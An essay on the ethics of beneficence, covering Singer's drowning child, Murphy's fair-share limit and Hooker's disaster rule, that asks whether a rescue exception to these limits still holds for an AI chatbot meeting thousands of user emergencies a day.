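# Emergency rescue as an exception to fair-share limits on helping, and what it means for an AI system connected to everyone

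## Limits on the duty to help strangers, and why emergencies strain them

Beneficence is the general duty to promote the well-being of others, including strangers. Most moral outlooks make some of it compulsory, so that refusing to help can be wrong and not merely ungenerous. In *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2018), the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity gives perhaps the most obvious case, in which someone is in great need and another person could help them a great deal with an insignificant sacrifice. Few people dispute that case. The difficulty, Cullity observes, is that there seem to be so many opportunities like it.

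Liam Murphy (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Help and beneficence*, describes a minimal view on which people must help only those to whom they stand in some special relation. It is hard to explain on this view why a passer-by must save a stranger's life when doing so is easy. A view that extends the duty to everyone can explain this, but because so many people need help, its defenders then have to say how much each person must give up, a problem Murphy calls intractable. Much of the later debate is an attempt to define a duty that is strong enough to require rescue in emergencies but still leaves helpers free to live their own lives.

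### The drowning child

The modern debate starts with Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", written in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. Giving What We Can hosts the full text as *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. By Singer's figures, keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost £464 million, and donors of all kinds had given about £65 million.

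In Singer's famous example, a man walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it. He clearly ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy. Singer presents this as an application of the general principle that anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. Giving up something comparable could mean causing something equally bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to bring about a good as important as the harm prevented.

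Singer also offers a weaker version, which requires people to prevent very bad things only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He believes the stronger version, but introduces the weaker one because he thinks hardly anyone could deny it, and because even the weaker one would overturn the way affluent people live.

Neither version mentions how far away the child is or how many other people could help. Singer addresses the number of helpers with an example. Suppose £5 from everyone in his position would be enough to feed, house and treat the refugees. Each person's duty would stop at £5 only if the others gave their £5 too, and Singer is fairly sure that they will not. A sixth pound from him would therefore still prevent suffering.

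The man at the pond has to do very little, but the principle behind the example demands far more, because it applies again as soon as he has finished. If he can save one life for the price of a coat, he can perhaps save another, whose need is just as great, for the price of a few dinners out. On the strong version, he must go on until he reaches what Singer calls the level of marginal utility, where giving more would cause him or his dependents as much suffering as the gift relieved. Singer accepts this and concludes that, as the world is, people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, except where exhaustion would make them less effective.

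John Arthur tried to limit the duty by disputing what counts as morally significant. In a later postscript, Singer agreed that people could think dressing fashionably matters morally without being obviously irrational. He conceded that the weaker principle makes it too easy for them to escape the duty, but he kept the stronger one.

### A thousand small requests

How much a person must give to strangers depends a good deal on how the cost is counted. Suppose someone receives 1,000 requests in a row, each for £20 that would save a stranger's life. Counting iterative cost means weighing each £20 against a life on its own, even at the thousandth request, so the person must pay every time and ends up £20,000 poorer. If we count aggregate cost instead, we add each new request to everything given so far. By request 501 the total is £10,020, and at some point the total may be too much to require.

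In *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, a review of Cullity's 2004 book of the same name, Jeffrey Brand-Ballard explains why the iterative count is hard to reject. Cullity makes the best case he can for it before ultimately rejecting it. The reason to help the 501st person is that he needs help. The help already given to 500 other people does not reduce his need, and it would be odd to offer it to him as an excuse. Treating all the needy as one very expensive claimant also overlooks that they are separate people.

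In *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, Daniel Koltonski describes where the iterative count leads. A trip to the cinema, a book and a dinner with one's partner are each too small to justify letting someone die, so the person must give up each of them, and then the next small pleasure, until almost nothing they care about is left. Cullity calls this result the Extreme Demand.

One reason to count a helper's sacrifices together is that the same person pays for all of them, even if a thousand different people ask. Koltonski's "Basic Thought" is that it matters a great deal, morally, for people to have space to live their own lives. The loss of that space doesn't show when each £20 is considered separately. Koltonski does not think this refutes Singer, though. He argues that the duty may be that demanding, in which case the well-off helper is another person wronged by a world full of desperate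 need.

Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests extra weight, which might let them avoid running totals. Robert Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, works out how much weight they would need. Suppose someone wants guitar lessons that cost $5,000, and the lessons matter to them a quarter as much as their own eyesight. Early treatment for trachoma, a disease that can blind, costs less than $2 a patient, so the same money would treat 2,500 people. To justify the lessons, the would-be guitarist must weigh their own interests 10,000 times as heavily as a stranger's. But that weighting would also allow them to refuse to spend a dollar on a bottle of water to put out a small fire that is about to ruin a stranger's uninsured $10,000 car.

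Noggle takes the general form of the problem from James Fishkin. A principle that requires people to save a life whenever the sacrifice is minor will overwhelm them once they apply it to millions of lives. A principle weak enough to avoid this will permit them not to help even when helping would take almost no sacrifice.

### Two limits, and the pond again

Several philosophers have therefore limited the total a person must contribute. Liam Murphy limits it to a fair share, which is what the person would have to contribute if everyone who ought to help did so. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argues that the real problem with utilitarianism is its unfairness to the people who comply with it. Under his compliance condition, a principle of beneficence must not demand more of them because others fail to do their part.

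Brad Hooker caps the total sacrifice that beneficence can require of an agent over time, though that total can be significant. He pairs this cap with a disaster rule, which requires agents to prevent disasters even when that means breaking other moral rules.

Singer's pond case is a problem for both limits. Noggle imagines Alice, who has already given as much as beneficence can require of her. She comes across a child drowning in shallow water and could save the child by wading in, which would only muddy her clothes. By the theory's standards, she may walk on and still be a beneficent person, because she has reached her limit. The result is the same whether that limit is her fair share or a lifetime cap.

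Cullity, who defends a limit of his own, replies that Alice can save the child and deduct the price of her ruined trousers from next month's donation to Oxfam. That works for people who are still giving, but Noggle answers that some people have finished, such as someone who gave a large inheritance to UNICEF or spent twenty years working with Médecins Sans Frontières. He adds a firefighter whose injuries from a heroic rescue have permanently deprived her of several of the goods that make a life go well. None of them has a future contribution to reduce. Ignoring what they have already given would solve the problem at the pond, but it would also bring back the problem of the thousand requests.

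Noggle concludes that limits of this kind are a mistake. He would treat beneficence as an imperfect duty, a standing commitment to other people's welfare as one of the serious aims of one's life. A person with such a commitment may pass up many chances to help but is never done with helping. Fiona Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, raises Noggle's objection against Hooker, but she thinks that Hooker's theory can avoid excessive demands without letting Alice walk on, provided that it separates different types of case in which someone could save a life. She says the hard part is doing this without drawing arbitrary distinctions.

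### The rescue exception

One way to separate the cases is to add a rescue exception: a duty to help in emergencies that holds even for someone who has already done a fair share or reached the cap. The limit then governs ongoing need, which is serious need that persists and is widespread, such as poverty. At the pond it gives way. In its simplest form:

**total demand = limit on general aid + cost of all emergencies met**

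In symbols, D = L + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ), where L is the fair share or the cap, n is the number of emergencies the agent comes across, and each e is the burden of helping in one of them.

The formula caps only L, the cost of helping with ongoing need. The agent counts everything she has already given when deciding whether to help with ongoing need (aggregate cost), but considers each emergency rescue separately (iterative cost), because Alice has to weigh the child's life against her muddy clothes and ignore her years of giving. The formula therefore has a smaller version of Singer's problem, since the costs of separate rescues can add up without limit. How noticeable the problem is depends on n, the number of emergencies the agent faces.

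For human beings, n is low. Suppose that L is £20,000 and that a person meets three emergencies in a lifetime, each costing £50 in spoiled clothes and lost time. The total demand is £20,150, and hardly anyone would call the extra £150 oppressive. Some rescues are far more dangerous or expensive, so a full account would also have to cover how much a rescuer must risk on any one occasion. But most people can accept an open-ended duty to rescue without giving up much, because they seldom meet emergencies.

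In Cullity's "nightmare scenario", which Koltonski discusses, a person constantly runs into people in mortal danger, in practically unlimited numbers, and could save each of them with little sacrifice. Cullity finds it more attractive to say that this person may spend the mornings saving lives and the afternoons living their own life. Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes There Is Nothing Wrong with Letting a Child Drown*, likewise answers Singer with a case of repeated drownings. If Cullity and Timmerman are right, the exception for emergencies needs its own limit once emergencies become frequent enough. Singer's defenders can reply that the people left to die in the afternoon have the same claim to be rescued as those saved in the morning.

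### A helper in contact with everyone

An AI helper is an AI system, such as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, that converses with very many people at once and can inform, refer, alert or act for them. In the same minute, one user might ask for a soup recipe, another might mention chest tightness that began an hour ago, and a third, drafting a complaint to a landlord, might mention in passing that the gas heater makes the whole family drowsy. The system can answer all of them. Telling the third user to get everyone outside and call for help takes only a few sentences and a little computing time.

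An AI system cannot wade into a pond or open a window, so it has to work through the user or someone else it can reach. Whom it can reach depends on the company that deploys it. One company might let the system message an emergency contact or pass a conversation to a human reviewer, while another might only let it exchange text with the user. The system also often knows only what the user has typed.

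Singer argued in 1971 that instant communication and swift transport had left people in rich countries with no excuse for ignoring distant need. They still had to look for it, or at least read about it in the newspaper, whereas people in need write to an AI helper themselves or mention the danger while asking about something else.

An example with invented but modest numbers shows how this affects the formula. If 300 million people each have one conversation a day with the system, and one conversation in 100,000 reveals an emergency, the system meets 3,000 emergencies a day, more than a person would expect to meet in many lifetimes. Each reply takes little effort, so the total burden might stay bearable as long as helping only means replying. But because helping takes so little effort, the system also loses the usual excuse for not helping. This opens the way to the expansion argument, which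 counts meeting any unmet need an AI helper can meet as a rescue and concludes that the exception removes the limit.

A "duty" of such a system can mean a duty of the system itself, if it is the kind of thing that has duties, or a rule that its makers ought to give it, in which case the obligation is theirs. Many people doubt that software can owe anybody anything, but the problem arises in either sense. A company that thinks of its product as a tool still has to decide what the product should do when a user mentions the drowsy family, and whether it should do the same for every user whose life is going badly in some slower way.

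Philosophers have proposed several features that distinguish emergencies from ongoing need, but developed them for helpers who meet a handful of emergencies in a lifetime. Do those features still pick out a limited set of cases when the helper is in contact with hundreds of millions of people? If not, what else could limit its duty to help?

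## Murphy's fair-share limit and cases of rescue

Murphy's limit starts from the familiar complaint of people who have done their part of a shared task and are left with the rest because others do nothing. Whether he needs a rescue exception depends on how he turns this complaint into a limit, because some rescues never trigger the limit.

### How the limit works

*Against Collective Consequentialism* (DiGiovanni, 2012) quotes the two parts of the compliance condition from Murphy's book. First, a moral principle should not demand more of an agent because she expects fewer others to comply with it. Second, when some people do not comply, it should demand no more of her than it would if everyone complied "from now on" and nothing else about her situation changed.

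The condition covers only agent-neutral principles, Derek Parfit's term for principles that give everyone the same aim. "Promote people's well-being" is agent-neutral, while "Keep your promises" is agent-relative because it gives each person the separate aim of keeping their own. If Tom breaks a promise to his sister, his neighbour does not have to keep it for him, so there is no question of how much of Tom's failure the neighbour should make up for. That question does arise with a shared aim, because everyone who drops out leaves more for the rest to do. According to Lambeth's *The Structure of the Duty of Beneficence* (2003), Murphy thinks that beneficence is the only agent-neutral part of morality, and that people should see it as a project they pursue together.

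Murphy builds the condition into what he calls the collective principle of beneficence. DiGiovanni breaks its use into three steps. The agent imagines a world in which everyone, starting now, does as much good as they can. She estimates how well off she would be in that world. Then she comes back to the actual world and does the most good she can there without ending up worse off than her estimate. As a formula:

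**most she must sacrifice = her well-being as things are − her well-being under full compliance**

"As things are" means the level she could reach by looking after her own interests. If that level is 100 points and full compliance would leave her with 80, she must sacrifice up to 20. Lambeth gives the example of a destitute person who has 10 points now and would have 50 if everyone else complied, because other people would help him. The formula gives a negative number, so he need not sacrifice anything.

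The imagined world determines only how much the agent must give up. How she should help within that limit depends on what other people actually do. If lifting a fallen beam takes two people and the other one stays at home, Murphy's principle does not require her to try lifting it alone.

Because of the words "from now on", people can't use the past as an excuse. The comparison begins with the child already in the pond, so someone can't refuse to ruin their shoes on the grounds that the child wouldn't be there if a babysitter had been paying attention.

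### Two children and two bystanders

In *Fairness and Fair Shares*, Horton (2011) imagines two passers-by, Jane and John, who come upon two drowning children. Each could save one child at a small sacrifice, but John refuses to help. The question is what Jane must then do.

Suppose that wading in would ruin a £100 pair of shoes and that beneficence requires nothing else of Jane or John this year. If both complied, each would save one child and lose £100, so Jane's limit is £100. She wades in and picks up the nearest child. If she can take the other child under her free arm at no further cost, Murphy's principle requires her to save both, because it limits only how much she loses, and her total loss is still £100 however many children she saves.

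DiGiovanni then supposes that Jane is holding one child in her right arm and can reach the other only with her left, which would ruin the watch on that wrist. If the watch cost £400, saving both children would cost her £500, which is £400 more than she would have lost if John had stayed, so the principle no longer requires her to save the other child. The same is true if the watch cost £5, because any loss above £100 takes her over the limit. DiGiovanni objects that a watch matters as little beside a child's life as a pair of shoes does, so anyone who accepts Singer's verdict on the original pond case should accept that Jane has to save both.

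In practice, beneficence does require other things of well-off people. Suppose that under full compliance Jane would also give £2,000 to relieve poverty, which raises her limit to £2,100. If she has not given any of it yet, she can lose her shoes and her watch and still be well below the limit. What she should do then depends on which use of her £2,100 would do the most good. Often that will be the pond rescue, which is quick and fairly certain to save a life. But Lambeth points out that the principle could require Jane to save both children, only one, or neither, depending on what else she could do with the same sacrifice. If she has already committed the £2,000, only £100 is left and losing the watch takes her over the limit again. DiGiovanni's case is therefore strongest when the person, like Noggle's Alice, has little or nothing left to give.

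Richard Arneson's version, which Noggle reports, has larger numbers. A hundred people are drowning. Mel and ninety-nine other bystanders are standing next to a hundred life-preservers, and nobody except Mel will throw one. Her fair share is one throw. Suppose a throw takes ten seconds and her fair share requires nothing else of her. Rescuing everyone would take her less than seventeen minutes, yet Murphy's limit allows her to stop after ten seconds and let ninety-nine people drown. Noggle grants that it is somehow unfair for Mel's duty to grow because the others do nothing, but he doubts that this intuition is stronger than the intuition that she must keep throwing.

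If throwing a life-preserver required no sacrifice from Mel, she would never go over her limit, and the principle would require all hundred throws. Lambeth notes that even the destitute person, who need not sacrifice anything, must carry out a rescue that involves no sacrifice. This hardly matters for human beings, whose rescues nearly always involve some sacrifice, but it could matter a great deal for an AI helper. If the system sacrifices nothing by warning a family about a faulty gas heater, it never reaches the limit at which Murphy's principle would let it stop, however many families it warns.

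Murphy's wording may also support Jane's critics. DiGiovanni calculates the rescuer's share as it stood while both adults were beside the pond. But suppose John has driven off and cannot get back in time. Even if everyone complied from that moment on, both children would be left to Jane, so on a literal reading her limit rises to cover the watch. This reading does not help in Mel's case, because the other ninety-nine bystanders are still there and could start throwing at any moment. It also lets John increase Jane's duty by leaving faster, which is odd because Murphy designed the condition to stop one person's failure from adding to another's duty.

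### Does Murphy exempt rescue?

Readers sometimes credit Murphy with an exception for rescue. The commentators who discuss the relevant passages do not find one.

Lambeth describes Murphy's 1993 article "The Demands of Beneficence" as a smaller, earlier version of the book. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, reads the article and the book the same way, as holding that nobody ever has to do more than they would if everyone did their part, even when children are drowning. In the 1998 encyclopedia entry, Murphy brings up emergencies only as a difficulty for the minimal view of helping. That difficulty shows that strangers can have a claim to be rescued, but not that they still have one against someone who has already done a fair share.

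Murphy (2000) admits in the book's last chapter that the collective principle does not fit common-sense reactions to rescue. Lambeth quotes him as writing that it "would be nice" if it did, "But it is not so." Murphy defends the mismatch in two ways. He appeals to arguments, including Peter Unger's in *Living High and Letting Die*, that rescues do not differ in kind from other ways of helping. He also points out that rival principles conflict with these reactions too. A principle requiring people always to do as much good as possible could require a passer-by to leave the child in the pond if the price of the ruined suit would save ten children in Eritrea.

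Horton cites the same part of the book for the claim that Jane need not save the other child, while Lambeth stresses that Murphy's principle will often require her to. The claims differ because Horton assumes that the rescue would take Jane beyond her fair share, whereas Lambeth includes cases in which she has not yet done her share. Neither attributes a special rule for rescue to Murphy.

In Lambeth's account, Murphy adds no duty to rescue to his collective principle, though two parts of his view could suggest that he makes an exception for rescue. First, nobody can calculate their full-compliance level while standing beside a pond, so Murphy expects people to rely on rules of thumb. "Rescue people when you can" is a good rule by his standard because many rescues require little sacrifice and are likely to succeed. Second, he says that the collective principle could not "plausibly stand alone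 as an account of the whole of morality", which leaves room for other duties. But the constraint he adds addresses a different problem. Taken alone, the principle would allow the destitute person to rob and kill for his own benefit until he reached the level he would enjoy under full compliance, so Murphy prohibits imposing losses on people when the principle does not require it.

### A separate duty, or a judgement of character

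Someone who accepts Murphy's limit could add a separate duty of rescue, since philosophers often treat rescue as separate already. Schroeder's *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence* (2013) describes what he takes to be the standard analysis, in which giving to Oxfam is an imperfect duty and pulling a child out of a pond is a perfect one. The imperfect duty leaves people some choice about when and how much to give, while the perfect duty leaves no such choice. *Distributive justice and beneficence* similarly distinguishes the duty of rescue, which it defines as a duty to provide large benefits to others whenever one can do so at a sufficiently low cost to oneself.

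The added duty would fall outside the compliance condition only if it were agent-relative. It would have to give Jane the aim of not leaving anyone to drown whom she herself could easily save. If the aim were instead that drowning people get rescued, Jane and John would share it, and John's departure would again raise the question of whose job the other child was. Under the agent-relative duty, Jane has a duty to both children as soon as she sees them. John's help would have spared her half the work, but when he leaves she only has to do what she already owed. Finley draws on Joel Feinberg to suggest something close to this, that each child plausibly has a right that a bystander save as many of them as he can without unreasonable risk to himself. On such a view, Mel owes a throw to each of the hundred people in the water.

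Adding a duty of rescue is acceptable in itself, since Murphy agrees that beneficence is only one part of morality, but it is hard to say what the duty covers. Using United Nations figures from 2002, Lambeth estimates that treating a case of malaria with a 75% chance of success costs $2.50. Paying for that treatment also provides a large benefit at a low cost. If it counts as a rescue, people owe it repeatedly, and the fair-share limit no longer protects them. If only the pond case counts, some feature of that case has to explain why. The usual suggestions include distance and being the only person able to help. Without an independent argument for one of them, the exemption is ad hoc, because its only support is that the theory gives the wrong answer without it.

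Murphy's reason for the limit makes such an argument harder to find. He thinks people should not have to take over other people's responsibilities, and rescuing the child John abandoned is a very clear example of doing so. If other people's failure to give limits what Jane owes the poor, why should John's failure not limit what she owes the child in the pond?

Murphy instead explains the common reaction without changing his verdict. People are appalled if Jane leaves a child to drown to save her watch, and he thinks they are reacting to her character. A readiness to rescue people does so much good overall that the collective principle itself favours having it, and Jane evidently lacks it. In his view, she has done nothing wrong but has shown that she is callous, which he calls "blameworthy right-doing".

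This explanation is principled, because Murphy judges character traits, like acts, by how much they promote well-being. But it does not exempt rescue from the limit. On Murphy's view, Jane may leave the water and go home, although a better person would stay. The obvious objection is that a child she could easily have saved will die. That is an objection to what she does, and it seems to be why we think badly of her character.

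Murphy's explanation also relies on the empirical claim that people who rescue without calculating usually do more good than people who stop to calculate. That is plausible for someone who comes across a few emergencies in a lifetime. If emergencies came up every hour, someone who rescued without calculating might spend all her time on demanding rescues and neglect ways of saving lives that take less effort. By Murphy's standard, the readiness to rescue would then be a worse trait to have, and he would have less reason to condemn Jane for lacking it.

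### Jane's complaint against John

Jane does have something to complain about. Horton and Finley both think that Murphy draws the wrong conclusion from it, though for different reasons.

Murphy is reluctant to call the demand on Jane unfair in the ordinary sense, because a principle that requires everyone to make up for others' failures treats them all alike. Horton answers with the case of Jake, a prisoner who agrees to a month of extra work in return for extra rations. When the month ends, the warden demands another month's work before he will hand over the rations. Jake has been cheated even if the warden does the same to every other prisoner. Similarly, it can be unfair to make people do more than their share even when the rule applies to everyone.

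Horton uses this point against Murphy, though he seems at first to be strengthening Murphy's case. Unfairness comes in degrees, and people regularly let more important things outweigh it. If the objection to taking up the slack is about fairness, it would be strange for it always to be decisive, however small the extra sacrifice and however much is at stake. Jane's complaint about losing a watch is weak, and a child's life easily outweighs it. If the extra sacrifice were large enough, her complaint might still be decisive.

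Lambeth describes a case in which the two sides are more evenly balanced. Bill and Maude are the only people who can teach the residents of an overpopulated village about birth control. Bill flies home to watch the Stanley Cup, and their visas will expire within weeks. Lambeth thinks reasonable people could disagree about whether Maude must do Bill's half of the work as well as her own. Such disagreement makes more sense if fairness is one consideration among several than if it is an absolute limit.

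Finley argues that John, not the demand for a second rescue, treats Jane unfairly, because he dumps his burden on her. He wrongs both Jane and the child he should have saved, even if Jane gets both children out. Finley finds a similar idea in Karnein, who holds that this unfairness does not count against the duty to take up slack at all. It matters afterwards, when deciding what the people who did nothing might owe to those who did their work for them. On Karnein's view, Jane would have to save both children and could then ask John to pay for the watch.

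Finley also gives the real example of a boat carrying around five hundred migrants that caught fire and sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than three hundred of them. Italy began a naval search and rescue programme, Mare Nostrum, which observers credit with saving some two hundred thousand people in about a year. Italy said it was unfair to pay for all the rescues alone and asked the rest of the European Union for help. The EU replaced the programme with Operation Triton, which critics accuse of concentrating on border control. Italy's complaint against the other governments was reasonable, but the people on the boats had not shirked anything, and they suffered when governments did less. Moreau (2024), in *Objectionable Obligations*, gives a name to duties like Italy's, which are genuine even though whoever has them can properly object to having them.

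Some would let the good done by an extra rescue outweigh the compliance condition. Murphy replies that they treat the people who do nothing like forces of nature, when those people could still decide to help. Lambeth answers that taking up the slack does not require this attitude, since Jane can shout at John to come back while she wades in.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who defended a fair-share view in 1981, feared that people would be tempted to contribute nothing if everyone knew that conscientious people would make up any shortfall. Finley replies that John is entitled to "expect" Jane to save both children only in the sense of predicting that she will, not in the sense of holding that she alone ought to. He remains responsible for his share whatever she does. Finley admits that this may not remove the temptation. DiGiovanni thinks charitable giving could have the opposite effect,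 because people who see others giving generously may give more themselves. But even if Cohen is right about charities, it would be hard to justify letting a child drown to discourage other people from neglecting their share.

If Horton or Finley is right, Murphy does not need a special exemption for rescue, because fairness never set an absolute limit. DiGiovanni concludes that if consequentialists have no reason to accept the limit for the two children, they have no reason to accept it for extreme poverty either. A malaria treatment costs $2.50, less than a watch, and the person who needs it has not shirked anything.

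Finley deliberately leaves open how much slack people must take up. On Horton's view, the complaint grows stronger as the extra sacrifice grows, so someone who has already given far more than her share might be entitled to refuse. But if her past sacrifices also count at the pond, Noggle's problem returns. After enough years of doing other people's share, Alice could again be permitted to walk past the drowning child, this time because muddying another pair of trousers would be unfair to her. To avoid this, Horton would need his own exception for rescue, and he would have to explain how rescue differs from giving to charity.

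## Hooker's rules on limited help and on preventing disasters

Murphy's theory lacks an exception for rescue, and Hooker's rule about preventing disasters doesn't fully supply one. Like Murphy, Hooker limits how much people must give up for strangers. He also requires them to prevent disasters, and a child's drowning is surely a disaster, but he limits that requirement too. His rule therefore doesn't require someone who has already given enough to save a drowning child, even if no one else is nearby.

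### Judging rules by the cost of teaching them

Act-consequentialists usually hold that an act is wrong if the agent could have done something with better results. Hooker is a rule-consequentialist. He compares whole codes of rules by their results and calls an act wrong if the best code forbids it. In a passage Woollard quotes, he defines the best code as the one with the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere internalise it in each new generation. He measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off. If two codes tie, he prefers the one closer to conventional morality, according to a review of his book *Ideal Code, Real World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

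An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker (2020) gives the example of an act with a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of one worth −3. Its expected value is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a moral code, and Hooker accepts that comparisons between codes will often be rough.

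Someone who has internalised a rule has done more than memorise it. If the rule forbids lying, she is reluctant to lie, feels guilty when she does and blames other people for doing it. Bringing children up to react this way takes time and effort, which Hooker counts as a cost of the code. In his encyclopedia entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), he compares a fairly simple and undemanding Code A with a more complicated and demanding Code B. Once people accept them, A is worth n and B is worth n + 5. But teaching A costs 1, and teaching B costs 7:

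**Code A = n − 1**

**Code B = n + 5 − 7 = n − 2**

A is the better code, although B would do more good among people who had already learned it.

Hooker expects the same thing to happen as codes demand more self-sacrifice. Children start out caring mostly about themselves and a few other people. Teaching them to make large sacrifices for strangers again and again would do a great deal of good, but it would go against strong inclinations. At some point, the extra burden of teaching a more demanding code outweighs the extra good.

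Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, doubts that the effort of teaching a moral code does much to limit what the code can demand. Novice Buddhists learn an impersonal ethics based on the belief that there is no enduring self. Other people have learned to accept human sacrifice or to carry out suicide attacks, and it is unclear that teaching them took much effort beyond starting early. These examples show that some people can learn extremely demanding rules, but they don't show how much effort it would take to teach such rules to nearly everybody, which Hooker has to estimate. Hooker bases his estimate on general observations about human nature, so it may not limit what a company can train an AI system to do.

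### What the two rules are for

Hooker thinks the best code would contain the familiar rules against attacking people, stealing, breaking promises and lying. People who tried to work out the best result each time would often get it wrong, frequently in their own favour, and nobody could rely on them. The code would also require people to take special care of their children and friends, and to do some good for everyone else.

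His rule of help covers that last requirement. Over time, people should help those in greater need, especially the worst off, even if their sacrifices add up to something significant. The rule is meant to require more than most people now do, but according to the review, Hooker sets the limit on total sacrifice low enough that nobody has to abandon all their other projects or their close relationships. He gives no figure and admits that "significant" is vague when applied to a whole life, but he thinks any very specific limit would be too inflexible.

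Hooker uses the disaster rule to answer the objection that rule-consequentialists worship rules. He says that even if lying is wrong, no one has to tell a murderer where his intended victim is hiding, because the best code also requires people to prevent disasters, and this requirement overrides the others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains that it applies only when much more is at stake than a slightly better result from lying.

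### Why the disaster rule needs a limit

Hooker points out that the starvation of innocent people is also a disaster. Someone with money to spare can often save some of them by giving to a good charity, and then save some of those still starving by giving more. An unlimited disaster rule would require her to keep giving, at least until she was poor herself. Because the disaster rule overrides other rules, it would bring back the demands that Hooker's limit on the rule of help was meant to remove.

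The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the conflict between the two rules with the example of Molly, who could prevent hundreds of children from going blind by donating her entire fortune to Oxfam. That many children going blind sounds like a disaster, yet on Hooker's view Molly can apparently keep her money. The reviewer agrees that people need not give up everything important to them, but suspects that most of us also think we must sometimes put the greater good ahead of personal projects.

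Hooker's solution, proposed in the 2020 chapter, is to limit both the rule about doing good and the rule about preventing disaster. Each can require significant self-sacrifice, but nothing beyond that. The disaster rule still requires a woman who has reached her limit to lie to the murderer if she sacrifices nothing by lying. But it can no longer require her to give up more of her money, time or comfort, whatever disaster that would prevent.

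Hooker argues that any limit on self-sacrifice implies a point at which people may refuse to sacrifice more. Woollard quotes his admission that this can seem "counterintuitively mean", and quotes him asking how anyone could be permitted to "shut the gates of mercy on mankind", a phrase from Thomas Gray's "Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard". Hooker made the argument in 2000 and repeated it twenty years later.

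Hooker allows one exception. Extreme self-sacrifice can still be a duty when it is the only way to achieve something comparable to saving a large proportion of humanity. Saving one drowning child is nowhere near that threshold. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) argues that teaching costs do not limit the disaster rule at all where human extinction is concerned. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, raising humanity's chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point would add 100 billion expected lives, and it's hard to see what teaching costs could outweigh that. The paper adds that ending lasting global harms such as hunger would also make survival more likely.

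If that is right, the exception could bring back the demand to relieve poverty that Hooker's limit was meant to restrict. Hooker could reply that one person's donation is almost never the *only* way to achieve so large a good. But this reply depends on reading his exception narrowly, and it gives no reason why small reductions in an enormous risk should matter less than a single dramatic rescue.

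### Does "disaster" have a boundary?

For Hooker, how bad things must get before they count as a disaster depends on which rule the agent would have to break. Christopher Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, quotes him as saying that a small disaster can justify breaking a small promise. It takes a larger disaster to justify stealing, and a much larger one to justify seriously injuring innocent people.

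Woollard shows why a single standard for whether one death counts as a disaster would not work. If one death never counted, nobody would be allowed to break a promise to save a life, but if it always counted, a surgeon would be allowed to cut off one person's legs to save someone else.

Woodard imagines a series of cases in which someone can prevent a harm only by breaking a promise to celebrate a friend's birthday. The harm is tiny in the first case and disastrous in the last. He argues that the person has the same reason to prevent the harm in every case, and that somewhere along the series it becomes strong enough to outweigh the promise. In his view, the disaster rule marks the cases in which this reason wins, rather than adding a separate reason to prevent disasters. If so, to call the drowning child's situation a disaster is only to say that Alice must help. It can't explain why she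 must help there and not in the case of famine.

Leonard Kahn and Woollard disagree about whether the series has an exact turning point. In *Rule consequentialism and disasters* (2013), Kahn argues that it does. He imagines a demon who will torture 8,000,000 Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie, and he should still lie if the number is 7,999,999. We can go on subtracting one Londoner at a time, but Kahn thinks we will eventually reach a number too low to be a disaster. Richard Arneson had asked why following the rules is wrong when it leads to disaster but not when it leads to a near disaster.

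Kahn answers that a situation is a disaster if allowing everyone to break the rule to prevent it would have greater net value than not allowing them to. On this definition, any given number of victims either is or isn't enough to make a situation a disaster, so there is an exact number at which breaking the rule becomes permissible.

Woollard agrees that rule-consequentialists should define a disaster by what the best code permits. She first objects to Kahn's example, since preventing a year's torture for one Londoner seems enough to justify a lie. Kahn can repair the example by making John cut off Harriet's finger instead. Her main objection is that Kahn ignores how hard the rule would be to teach. Suppose the code permitted cutting off a finger to save 40 people from torture but forbade it to save 39. Children would have to learn to see an enormous moral difference between two almost identical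 situations, and they could reasonably ask why one more victim matters so much.

A rule that makes pain matter differently on Tuesdays would be hard to teach for the same reason. Telling people that the best code treats Tuesdays as special would not help, because they would want to know why. Exact limits are sometimes justified. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour, for example, helps drivers avoid dangerous speeds and makes punishment fairer. But cases involving demons are too rare for most people to need an exact limit.

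Woollard concludes that some cases have no definite answer. If John breaks the rule in one of them, blame may be inappropriate, though he ought to feel a kind of regret. Hooker likewise suspects that we would distrust a theory that gave exact answers in such cases. Kahn could reply that one code must still be best, however hard it is to identify, but Woollard's view is stronger if the codes being compared are ones that ordinary people have to learn. She also concedes that if there were good reasons for an exact boundary, rule-consequentialists could use them too.

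### Alice after she has finished

Hooker can't answer the case of Alice, who passes the drowning child after reaching her limit, by saying that the limit is vague. We can suppose that she is far past it, and muddying her clothes would still be a further sacrifice. Noggle quotes Hooker as accepting that people need not go beyond the threshold "even to save lives". This is especially awkward for Hooker because he defends rule-consequentialism partly by claiming that it fits the moral convictions we hold after careful reflection.

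Cullity, who suggests that Alice deduct the cost from a later donation, also argues that saving a life directly is better than saving one indirectly, which would explain why she should choose the child over Oxfam. Noggle does not address this argument, but disputes the assumption that she is still paying in instalments.

Cullity asks whether a person's overall policy on spending is reasonable, and he thinks a policy of stopping for good on a certain date is hard to defend. He denies that help given over a lifetime adds up to a total after which people owe nothing more. Noggle replies with the example of someone who has given up nearly every other good thing in life to help strangers for most of her adult years. She can now have even a modest life of her own only if she retires from helping. Since Cullity thinks beneficence cannot require people to give up such goods, she seems entitled to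 stop.

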